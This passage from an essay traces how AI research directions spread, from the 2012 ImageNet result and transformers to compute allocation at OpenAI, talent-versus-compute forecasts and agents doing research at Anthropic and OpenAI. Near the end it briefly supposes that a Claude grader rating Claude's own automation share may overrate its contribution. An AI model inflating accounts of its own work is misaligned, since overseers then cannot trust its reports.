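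From 1995 to 2007, conferences rejected papers on neural networks and almost nobody funded the work. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept a small group going with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer vision researcher recalled that when LeCun visited the laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to eat with him. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected the group's papers in 2007, the group organised its own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and drove people there. LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?"

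These stories come partly from anonymous interviews with French researchers who took part in the revival, so they may make the opposition sound more foolish than it was. The researcher who told the story about LeCun also said that only about five laboratories in the world could get neural networks to work. The group was isolated mainly within machine learning and computer vision. In Cardon and colleagues' own count of cited publications, neural networks overtook the older approach of programming explicit rules in the mid-1990s.

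The sceptics included very able mathematicians. They were right that neural networks lacked the guarantee, but they overestimated how much it mattered. This complicates Wentworth's argument, because in this case some highly competent people defended the popular method.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly competition, which they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers then tested the programs on new images. Each program could make five guesses per image, because a photograph labelled only "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The error rate was the share of test images for which all five guesses were wrong.

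In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, from the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers. Its error rate was 16.4%. The second-placed team, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next three had 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. The gap between the top two was far too large to be due to chance, since the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0–16.8% for Toronto and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo. The older methods had also stopped improving. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%, although the categories changed between the two years.

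Krizhevsky presented the result at a computer vision conference that October. According to a researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues, leading figures in the audience protested that the method could not work. Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the networks were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same.

The result was easy to judge because researchers could compare two error rates without understanding or liking neural networks. Specialists had competed on this test for three years, so they couldn't easily dismiss the test once they lost. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks that without tests like ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept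 deep learning, and perhaps still wouldn't have.

### How quickly researchers changed methods

The competition changed within a year. In the table, "hand-designed features" means that people wrote rules for picking out edges, corners and other details before the program began to learn.

| Year | Teams | Winner's error rate | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
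| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |

The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep neural networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. Some of the growth in the number of teams in 2013 came from a new contest in finding every object in a picture, but 18 of the 24 teams entered the original contest, three times as many as in 2012. Half of those 18 beat Toronto's 2012 score. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the competition.

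Some of the losing teams switched to neural networks. Oxford's team came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and a support vector machine. In 2014 it came second, with an error rate of 7.3%, using neural networks of up to 19 layers. But only three of the five teams that lost to Toronto returned in 2013, so most of that year's entrants had not competed the year before. Newcomers seem to have changed the competition more than the teams that switched, although some newcomers may have used other methods elsewhere.

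Competitors want to win, so we would expect them to change methods faster than other researchers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) studied ordinary conference papers, following 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, between 2003 and 2012. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, which had published 5,163 papers by 2022. Over the same decade, the topics at the two older conferences became steadily more like those at ICLR.

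Bao and colleagues measured how similar each of the 5,359 authors' new papers were to that author's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not count how many authors took up neural networks. After 2012, authors whose new papers were 10 points more similar to their earlier ones ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations but published about 0.28 more papers a year. The difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and grew after that.

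A researcher who ignored deep learning in 2014 therefore lost little at first, and may have published more than colleagues who were learning it. Psychologists had a similar reason to avoid preregistration. The evidence is only correlational, however. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of authors, the more persistent authors still published more, but the difference in citations could have been due to chance.

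The older conferences also changed because different people were publishing in them. Bao and colleagues could follow 1,398 members of the group in 2012 but only 588 in 2015. Part of this fall is due to how they chose the group, since members had to have published by 2012 but not afterwards. Those who left were more often junior researchers with few papers, and some of the others may have moved to ICLR.

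### Who made the switch happen

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept neural network research going, and Hinton's students built the program that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Without this group, the field's switch to neural networks would probably have come later. But the support of well-known scientists was not enough to cause it, since the three had been making the same case for years. They had little influence at the leading conferences until they had a result that was hard to dispute.

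Ordinary researchers adopted the method very quickly once they had seen the result, which fits the median-researcher claim better. They didn't all wait for the most eminent people in computer vision, some of whom were still objecting in October 2012. But they hardly had to use their own judgement, because anyone could see what a gap of almost ten percentage points meant.

Bao and colleagues report that previously successful authors and established teams adapted more slowly, which would also count against the idea that top researchers led the change. This part of their evidence is weak, because their analysis compares each author with the same author in other years and combines the years before and after 2012. It mainly shows that researchers stay closer to their earlier work after a productive year, whether or not the field is changing. An author who had always worked on neural networks would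 also count as slow to adapt.

Better hardware helps explain why the switch came in 2012 and not ten years earlier. In 2009, researchers showed that graphics processors, chips made for video games, could train a neural network up to 70 times faster, enough to cut a ten-week calculation to a day. There was also far more data by 2012. LeCun's group had earlier shown good results on 60,000 handwritten digits, but this had not persuaded users of support vector machines, which did well on small datasets.

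In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades before they won. But cheap graphics processors alone did not cause the switch to neural networks, since a team from Amsterdam had already used one in the 2011 competition to train a support vector machine.

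Free software made it easy to copy the winners' methods. The Oxford team built its 2014 networks with Caffe, a program that Yangqing Jia had written at Berkeley. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, came fourth in 2013. A year later another lone entrant, Liu Liu, got an error rate of 16.0%, slightly lower than the Toronto team's in 2012.

Companies soon began to hire people with these skills. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun late that year. Two of the eight members of Google's winning 2014 team, Jia and Pierre Sermanet, had competed for universities the year before. But most teams in the competition had already switched to neural networks by then, so hiring by companies, like hiring by universities, probably didn't start the change.

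Hardware, data and the work of a small group made neural networks good enough to win the competition. The competition and free software then let typical researchers see this and join in. It's hard to say how much each factor mattered, because they all arrived within a few years of each other.

### Benchmarks as a route of spread

ImageNet was a benchmark, a shared task with a fixed dataset, a scoring method and a public ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, an American military research agency that had the money and authority to make shared tests the norm in AI. A few funders and dataset builders had therefore decided how the field would compare methods, though typical researchers may have been the ones who chose neural networks.

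The choice of test can also favour one method. Neural networks improve greatly with more data, so a test with 1.2 million training images suited them. If Li and her colleagues had collected only 10,000 images, support vector machines might have won, and researchers could have drawn the opposite conclusion from an equally fair competition.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks helped deep learning take over and then left the field too uniform. Several other approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks (which represent knowledge as linked probabilities), faded quickly around 2014. According to the account of Koch and Peterson's work in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), this happened partly because researchers can reliably raise a neural network's score by making it larger. Benchmarks reward accuracy more than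 qualities that are harder to score, such as whether people can understand how a program reached its answer.

Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers can publish in top venues only by beating the highest score, their safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". A benchmark can therefore speed up adoption of a method that already wins while making it harder to develop one that needs ten years of work before it wins anything. LeCun's networks were a method of the second kind in the 1990s.

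### The transformer and very large language models

AI researchers have made two more large shifts since 2012, both within neural networks. The first was to the transformer, a type of network in which each word of a text can draw directly on every other word. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017, and it beat earlier systems on a standard translation benchmark. The second shift was to very large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a transformer with 175 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 3,000 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet winner had.

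The dates in the table are approximate, because nobody has counted adopters in the same way for all three shifts.

| Shift | From first clear result to wide use | Main resistance | What a typical researcher needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 to about 2014 in image recognition | Experts in hand-designed features and support vector machines | Free software and a graphics processor |
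| Transformers | 2017 to about 2021 | Image researchers whose existing networks still worked well | Free software or a trained model to download |
| Very large language models | 2020 to about 2023 | Language researchers who doubted that size was enough or objected to the costs | Access to a model that a company had trained |

Transformers met little organised opposition. Most researchers already used neural networks, so they could keep most of their skills. Google made switching easier in 2018 by releasing BERT, a trained transformer that a researcher could adapt to a new task in a few hours on one graphics processor. Image researchers had less reason to switch until 2020, when another Google team showed that transformers trained on many more pictures could match the networks they already used. A report quoted in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) said that transformers "took the machine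 learning world by storm in 2021".

The turn to very large models divided language researchers more. Some argued that predicting words was not the same as understanding them, and others objected to the models' energy use or to the biases they learned from training text. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field and asked them to guess what their peers believed. The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers thought larger models would solve the field's important problems.

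This matters for the median-researcher claim because it suggests that people may follow a direction partly because they think everyone else believes in it. The survey took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which the success of large models was obvious even to people outside the field.

A typical researcher could repeat the 2012 result at home but could not train anything like GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars in computing alone. Most researchers joined the shift to large models by studying or using ones that a few companies had built, so they had much less say in what those companies built next.

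### Recommendations on social media

AI researchers now publish far more papers than anyone can read, and many rely on social media to find the important ones. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that regularly recommend new machine learning papers to large audiences. Aran Komatsuzaki runs one, and a person known as AK runs the other. Half of the papers they shared had been online for less than a day.

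Weissburg and colleagues matched 6,890 papers that AK had shared and 955 that Komatsuzaki had shared with papers that neither had shared. The papers in each pair came from the same year and the same conference or journal, and had similar topics and about equally prominent authors. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches.

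AK and Komatsuzaki might be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. To check, the researchers compared the papers' conference review scores, which they had for only 939 pairs (13% of the total), and found no significant difference. Before they used these scores to adjust for quality, a recommended paper was 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half of papers and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. After the adjustment, the effects were smaller but still statistically significant.

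The true effect is probably smaller than the gap between the medians. Reviewers' scores may not reflect how exciting a paper looks on the day it appears, which is what someone choosing papers to share would notice. Randomised trials in other fields found that promoting papers on Twitter had no significant effect on citations. AI researchers use the site more than most scientists, so those results may not apply to them.

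If even part of the effect is real, two people who mainly pass on other people's work have helped decide which papers thousands of researchers notice. Their influence comes from the size of their audience, so they don't need to be among the most competent researchers. Chu and Evans found that a new paper in a large field can reach the top of the citation rankings in under a year, and being shared by people with large audiences may be one way this happens. But Weissburg and colleagues measured citations, not whether anyone used the papers' methods.

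### Judging from ideas that won

Nearly every entrant in the ImageNet competition was using neural networks by 2014, two years after the 2012 result but 28 years after the 1986 paper on backpropagation. A good idea may have to wait decades, even if a field can move within a few years once the idea has clearly won. Researchers could move this fast partly because the new method was easy to copy and did better at a task they already cared about. A new way of making AI systems safer might have neither advantage.

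The history of neural networks is also a poor guide to how often an unpopular idea deserves more support, because people write histories of the ideas that won. Suppose 20 small groups each spend 15 years on a method that the rest of their field rejects, and one group turns out to be right. Historians will interview that group, and its critics will look stubborn, even though they were right about the other 19 methods.

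Capsule networks were a promising idea that few researchers adopted, even though Hinton, one of the most famous people in the field, backed them. He and two colleagues introduced them in 2017 to help image-recognition programs keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They read handwritten digits very well, even overlapping ones. But they ran slowly on graphics processors, which are best at multiplying large tables of numbers, and they did not beat ordinary networks on more complicated pictures.

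Capsule networks may have lost the hardware lottery, or they may just have been a worse method. It's hard to tell, because researchers seldom spend years trying to make a slow method competitive. Chips that suit today's methods could make this worse. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if companies design chips for transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a program improves a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

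## Who sets research direction inside AI companies

A university researcher can adopt a new method without asking anyone if it runs on the computers she already has. At the companies that build the largest AI models, a proper test of an idea may need thousands of processors that colleagues also want to use. These companies publish only part of their research, so people elsewhere may not hear of a method they could have adopted. Inside these companies, an idea advances mainly when the people who allocate computing power back it.

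Suppose Ben, a typical researcher at an AI company, finds a change that makes small models learn 20% faster. He can convince the nine other people on his team within a week. But some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones, so other teams will wait for a trial on a large model, which Ben can't start himself. If the people above him refuse to approve one, the change won't spread beyond his team, even if many typical researchers like it.

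### How OpenAI chooses between 300 projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gives the fullest first-hand account in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025). Every one to two months, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. OpenAI's 500 or so researchers learn the company's priorities from the ranking, which also guides how much compute each project gets. Chen said that people try to make "backroom deals" for processors, and that the hardest decisions are those where he has to say no.

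Two people are 0.4% of 500 researchers. By the earlier formula, each would need an influence weight of 249 to match everyone else combined, and people who can deny a project processors may well have that much influence. But they can't study every project closely. Spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours, nearly four working weeks, so they presumably rely on what team leaders tell them.

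Chen's main example of a good decision was OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which go through a problem step by step before they answer. The company committed to them more than two years before the interview, when its existing methods were still producing good results. Chen called this "a very unpopular bet", but didn't make clear whether he meant inside OpenAI or in the whole field. He chose to talk about this bet partly because it succeeded, and we don't know how many other unpopular bets he and Pachocki made that failed.

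Chen also said that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training the models it releases. But *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a news report from early 2026, quotes a complaint that original "blue-sky research" had become hard to do there and that life outside the central teams was "increasingly political". Chen rejected this and pointed to hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

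Both accounts could be accurate. If 10 of the 300 projects got 80% of the research compute, they would average 8% each, and the other 290 would average about 0.07%. OpenAI would still have hundreds of projects that began with ordinary researchers, but very few of those researchers could test an idea at full scale.

Leaders can also move compute from one line of work to another. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises a 2026 interview with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He said the company had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that does difficult work for users, and did not have enough compute for both. OpenAI had already moved compute from Sora, its video generator, to another branch of its research.

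An eminent researcher who doesn't control the budget may get much less compute than the company promised. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team was co-led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a member of the team that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that share. The team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and nobody had defined how to count the 20%.

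All this evidence is about one company, and much of it comes from executives who want to recruit researchers or from people unhappy with how the company treated them. Other companies may share out compute more widely.

### Estimates of the gap between top and median researchers

Letting a few people choose research directions makes more sense if they are much better at choosing. This skill, research taste, is knowing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in AI models, separates strategic taste (picking a good problem) from tactical taste (picking a good way to attack it). It also calls taste a multiplier on compute, since someone who picks better experiments learns more from the same compute.

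Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind roughly how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. For the choice of experiments alone, it was 3.25 times.

Eight friends are a very small sample, and nobody has ever worked at a company like either of the two in the question. The answers also compare the best researchers with the median researcher only within companies that hire selectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, without data, that the median researcher at these companies has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher in the world.

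Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that built the gap into a computer model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment she selects. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.70, not far from the 3.25 in the earlier survey. The modellers also have answers from 12 people on how taste varies between the median and the top, but they advise readers to treat these answers very cautiously.

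The model assumes a lognormal distribution, the shape that Shockley proposed for scientists' output. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by

3.70^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

A researcher two standard deviations above the median, ahead of about 98% of colleagues, therefore gets 2.3 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does. For the whole company, the model uses

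research effort = average research taste × rate of experiments

The model averages taste across a company's researchers, giving each the same weight, which doesn't fit Chen's account of OpenAI. With these numbers, the average is only about 1.09, so the company would hardly do better than one made up of median researchers. If two people with a taste of 2.3 picked all the experiments, the company's taste would be 2.3. A critic of the model raised a similar objection, and one of the modellers replied that they had meant to replace the simple average but had run out of time.

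The gap between top and median researchers matters most to the forecast once AI systems can do all the coding. After that, a shortage of compute for experiments limits what faster coding can add, and progress depends more on taste. The modellers therefore ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate, with each doubling of research speed taking less time than the one before. A wide gap makes this more likely, because an AI system then gains more with each step up through the human range.

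With Lifland's median values, progress slows down instead, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% of them each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the previous one. In those cases, if the first doubling took 12 months, all the later ones together would take at most about 28 more, though this calculation ignores physical limits.

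The gap is only one input to the forecast. The modellers attribute most of the change since their previous forecast to another input, the speed at which AI systems acquire taste. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simpler method that doesn't use the gap. It uses how much AI already speeds up coders to predict when AI will do all the coding.

### What the pay offers of 2025 measure

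Judging by pay, the gap between top and typical researchers seems far larger than these surveys suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year and the most sought-after company researchers earn over $30 million. If pay were proportional to skill, those company researchers would be 600 times as good as a postdoc. In 2025 Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million.

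Epoch AI argues that the gap in pay between researchers is much larger than the gap in skill. A few researchers can improve a product that almost a billion people use, so even a slight advantage in skill is worth a lot. If a model earns $20 billion a year, and choosing a candidate with slightly better judgement over the next one would raise that by half a percent, the choice is worth $100 million a year.

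Rivalry raises top researchers' pay further, because companies that believe they are in a race will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Their high pay may therefore reflect more than their research taste.

Chen's account suggests that the offers reflected Meta's needs more than what researchers are worth across the industry. He said that before Meta hired anyone from OpenAI, it approached half of his direct reports, and all of them declined. OpenAI did not match the offers, and according to Chen many people stayed for far less. He has every reason to present it this way, but the refusals show that some researchers would not move even for what Meta offered.

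### Whether people or computing power are the limit

Some people think all this attention to talent is misplaced, because a company with brilliant researchers and too few processors can't find out which of their ideas work. Economists frame the question as how easily researchers can replace compute. They often use this formula, in which *K* is compute for research, *L* is the number of researchers, both relative to today's level, and *Y* is the resulting research progress:

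*Y* = (*αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*α* sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is higher when replacement is easier. The table uses *α* = 0.5 and shows what happens to research progress if a company adds researchers but no compute.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
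|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the progress | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

In the last row, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double the rate of progress. An elasticity below 1 always produces such a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute, using the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simpler version of their model implies that researchers can replace compute fairly easily, but the version that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models implies that they hardly can. Eleven years of data from four companies are not enough to choose between the two versions with any confidence.

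*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research, but that inputs in other industries often need each other. Forethought's researchers are more hopeful. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they accept that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, but they think there are plausible workarounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland list several, such as running smaller experiments, checking more carefully for bugs and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear.

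Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters less than some economic estimates imply. Kokotajlo and Lifland report informal polls about the effect of having ten times as much compute or a tenth as much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a formula with an elasticity of exactly 1, in which research progress is proportional to compute raised to the power of about two thirds.

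| Source | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 6 AI safety researchers | 60% | 1.2 times |
| Poll of 185 people on Twitter | not asked | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for leading companies | 40% | not given |
| Formula with a power of two thirds | 22% | 4.6 times |

Most people in the polls didn't train the largest models, so they may have needed less compute than researchers at leading companies. They were also judging their own work, while the formula describes a whole company.

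The same post proposes giving research teams randomised compute budgets, which would be a true experiment, unlike the studies of famous scientists. A company could double the compute of half its teams, chosen at random, and compare the results after six months. It would have to accept that some of its processors went to worse projects during that time.

Talent still matters when compute is scarce. The formula counts researchers but leaves out how well they choose experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would learn from the same two. As compute gets scarcer, the number of researchers matters less and who picks the experiments matters more.

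### A few large ideas or many small ones

How much these choices matter also depends on whether progress comes from hundreds of small improvements or a few large ideas. A company's leaders can overlook most small improvements without much harm, as long as ordinary researchers keep finding more, but wrongly rejecting one large idea could set the company back years.

An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of more than 10,000 in ten years. About 97 efficiency gains of 10% each would produce a 10,000-fold improvement, since 1.1⁹⁷ is roughly 10,000, but so would one thousandfold gain and one tenfold gain.

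Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the gain. The innovations they tested individually in small models, together with those measured in other papers, accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest seemed to come from one change, replacing an older kind of text network with the transformer. This gain had not shown up in the small tests because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

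This finding suggests that one large idea accounted for most of the progress, although the estimate depends on the starting point. The rate would be much slower if measured from an early transformer instead of from the networks it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from their experiments to models far larger than they could train.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large models, and illustrates the consequences with an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a system only up to the level that its training compute can support. If compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times better, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more processors.

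Some evidence suggests that small improvements matter. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and other areas of computing, where progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. But the programs Grace reviewed were very different from today's language models, and Grace warned that the areas with good records were probably the ones that had improved fastest. Chen also said that training a large model depends on many engineering gains of a few percent, and that a company that ranks researchers above engineers has already lost.

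Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says three ideas are the basis for AI as capable as people: transformers, very large-scale training on text, and reasoning. People tend to remember the large ideas and forget the thousands of fixes that made them work, so his list may be too short.

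Typical researchers have particular trouble with large ideas whose advantage grows with scale. A new design might be no better than the old one in a small model, but its efficiency relative to the old one might double whenever compute rises a hundredfold. With 100 million times as much compute, it would be 16 times as efficient. A student who tested it would see no difference and drop it. Only someone with a very large budget could discover that it works, and that person would need a reason to try it before any good evidence existed.

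### How ideas pass between companies

Companies can learn a rival's method by hiring its researchers, reading its papers or studying the models it releases. Feynman diagrams spread in a way similar to hiring, through researchers who moved between institutions. A researcher who moves between AI companies can also say which expensive experiments failed, and those failures may never be published. The new employer still needs the compute to use what it learns.

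The lag between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, gives a rough idea of how long copying takes. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured this lag with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results from particular kinds of task, where the gap is longer.

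| Date of estimate | Measure | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

*How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they can see. The author cautions that some private testers may have run open models through services that worsened the models' performance.

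None of these figures directly measures how fast ideas spread. A company that fully understands a rival's method may still be months behind because it has fewer processors or worse data, so the gap can be longer than the time it took to learn the method. The gap can also be shorter, because developers can train a model on a rival model's answers, which copies some of its abilities without revealing how the rival produced them. Two companies may also have the same idea independently.

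The figures also leave out the time a method spends inside the company that developed it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, although it did not fully catch up. By Chen's account, OpenAI had committed to reasoning before December 2023. The idea therefore took at least 13 months to get from OpenAI's research plan to a capable open model, and outsiders had no released model to study for at least the first nine.

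The four months were still quick, since open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, released in 2023. Rivals can see from a released model that a method works, even if they can't see how, and that may be enough for a company's leaders to move a large budget. The Toronto team's ImageNet result had a similar effect on researchers who had ignored neural networks, but the team also explained its method.

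### What would speed up or slow down a change of paradigm

Once a company's leaders were convinced of a new paradigm, they could redirect much of its research within half a year if they review projects every one to two months and budgets every quarter. They would not have to wait for most of their staff to agree. Rivals would probably follow within months of a convincing release, as they did with reasoning models.

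If the leaders of AI companies think alike, it might take much longer for any company to seriously try an unpopular idea. Suppose five companies could each afford to test the idea, and each has a 10% chance of backing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 41% a year (1 − 0.9⁵), and the average wait is about two and a half years. If their leaders all think alike, the chance stays at 10% and the average wait is ten years. Leaders who hire from the same few companies and watch the same rivals are unlikely to decide fully independently.

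Commercial pressure could also lengthen the wait. Chen argued that a company that finds the next paradigm gains far more than one that beats a rival's model by a few weeks, and a leader who believes this has a reason to take risks. But if a company lacks the compute for the two products at the top of its list, an idea that may need five years of work is easy to put off. A safety method with no commercial benefit is even easier to put off, since rivals would not rush to copy it.

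The group that kept neural network research going before 2012 could train small networks at universities for very little money. A researcher whose idea works only in very large models needs an amount of compute that only a few companies have. If those companies turn the idea down, she can't show that they were wrong. If she had the idea while working at one of them, she may not be free to tell anyone outside the company about it.

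## AI agents as researchers

Inside at least two of the companies that build the largest AI models, agents now work more hours than people do. An agent is a program that uses a language model to do a task in many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and reporting the result. A company can run thousands of agents at once, many of them copies of the same model. If such copies do much of a field's research, it is no longer obvious who the field's typical and top researchers are.

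### What "typical" and "top" mean for copies of one model

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, so they all start with the same knowledge and skills. They differ only in their instructions, the files they have read and the random choices the model makes as it writes. The median agent would be as competent as the best one. Some agents would still get better results than the rest, but mostly because they had better luck or easier tasks.

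Running many copies of an AI agent raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each copy has a 5% chance of finding a method that works, a single attempt will usually fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. A mediocre model can then produce an excellent result, provided somebody can tell which of the 50 attempts worked. Extra attempts don't help if the copies fail because of a mistaken assumption they all share.

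The value of having many copies therefore depends on how similar their errors are. If *N* agents judge an idea, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average judgement is as reliable as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table applies this to 30,000 agents, roughly the number that Anthropic runs at once. The correlations are only examples.

| Correlation between two agents' errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
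|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Even a slight correlation between agents removes most of the benefit of having many of them. It also makes a count of adopters misleading. If 30,000 agents adopt a method because one engineer added a line to their instructions, the adoptions all result from one decision, and that engineer has a very large influence weight.

Some people also direct far more agent work than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Someone who directs about twelve times as much agent work as a colleague can test more of her own ideas, whether or not they are better than the colleague's.

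### How much of the research agents do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale used, which Epoch AI developed, Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

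Anthropic measured all this itself, using Claude. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the grader may well do so too.

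OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

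People at OpenAI still choose the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents write, but on its own this is weak evidence that people make those decisions. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, so the share might stay small even if agents made every such decision. Stronger evidence is that, among tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once.

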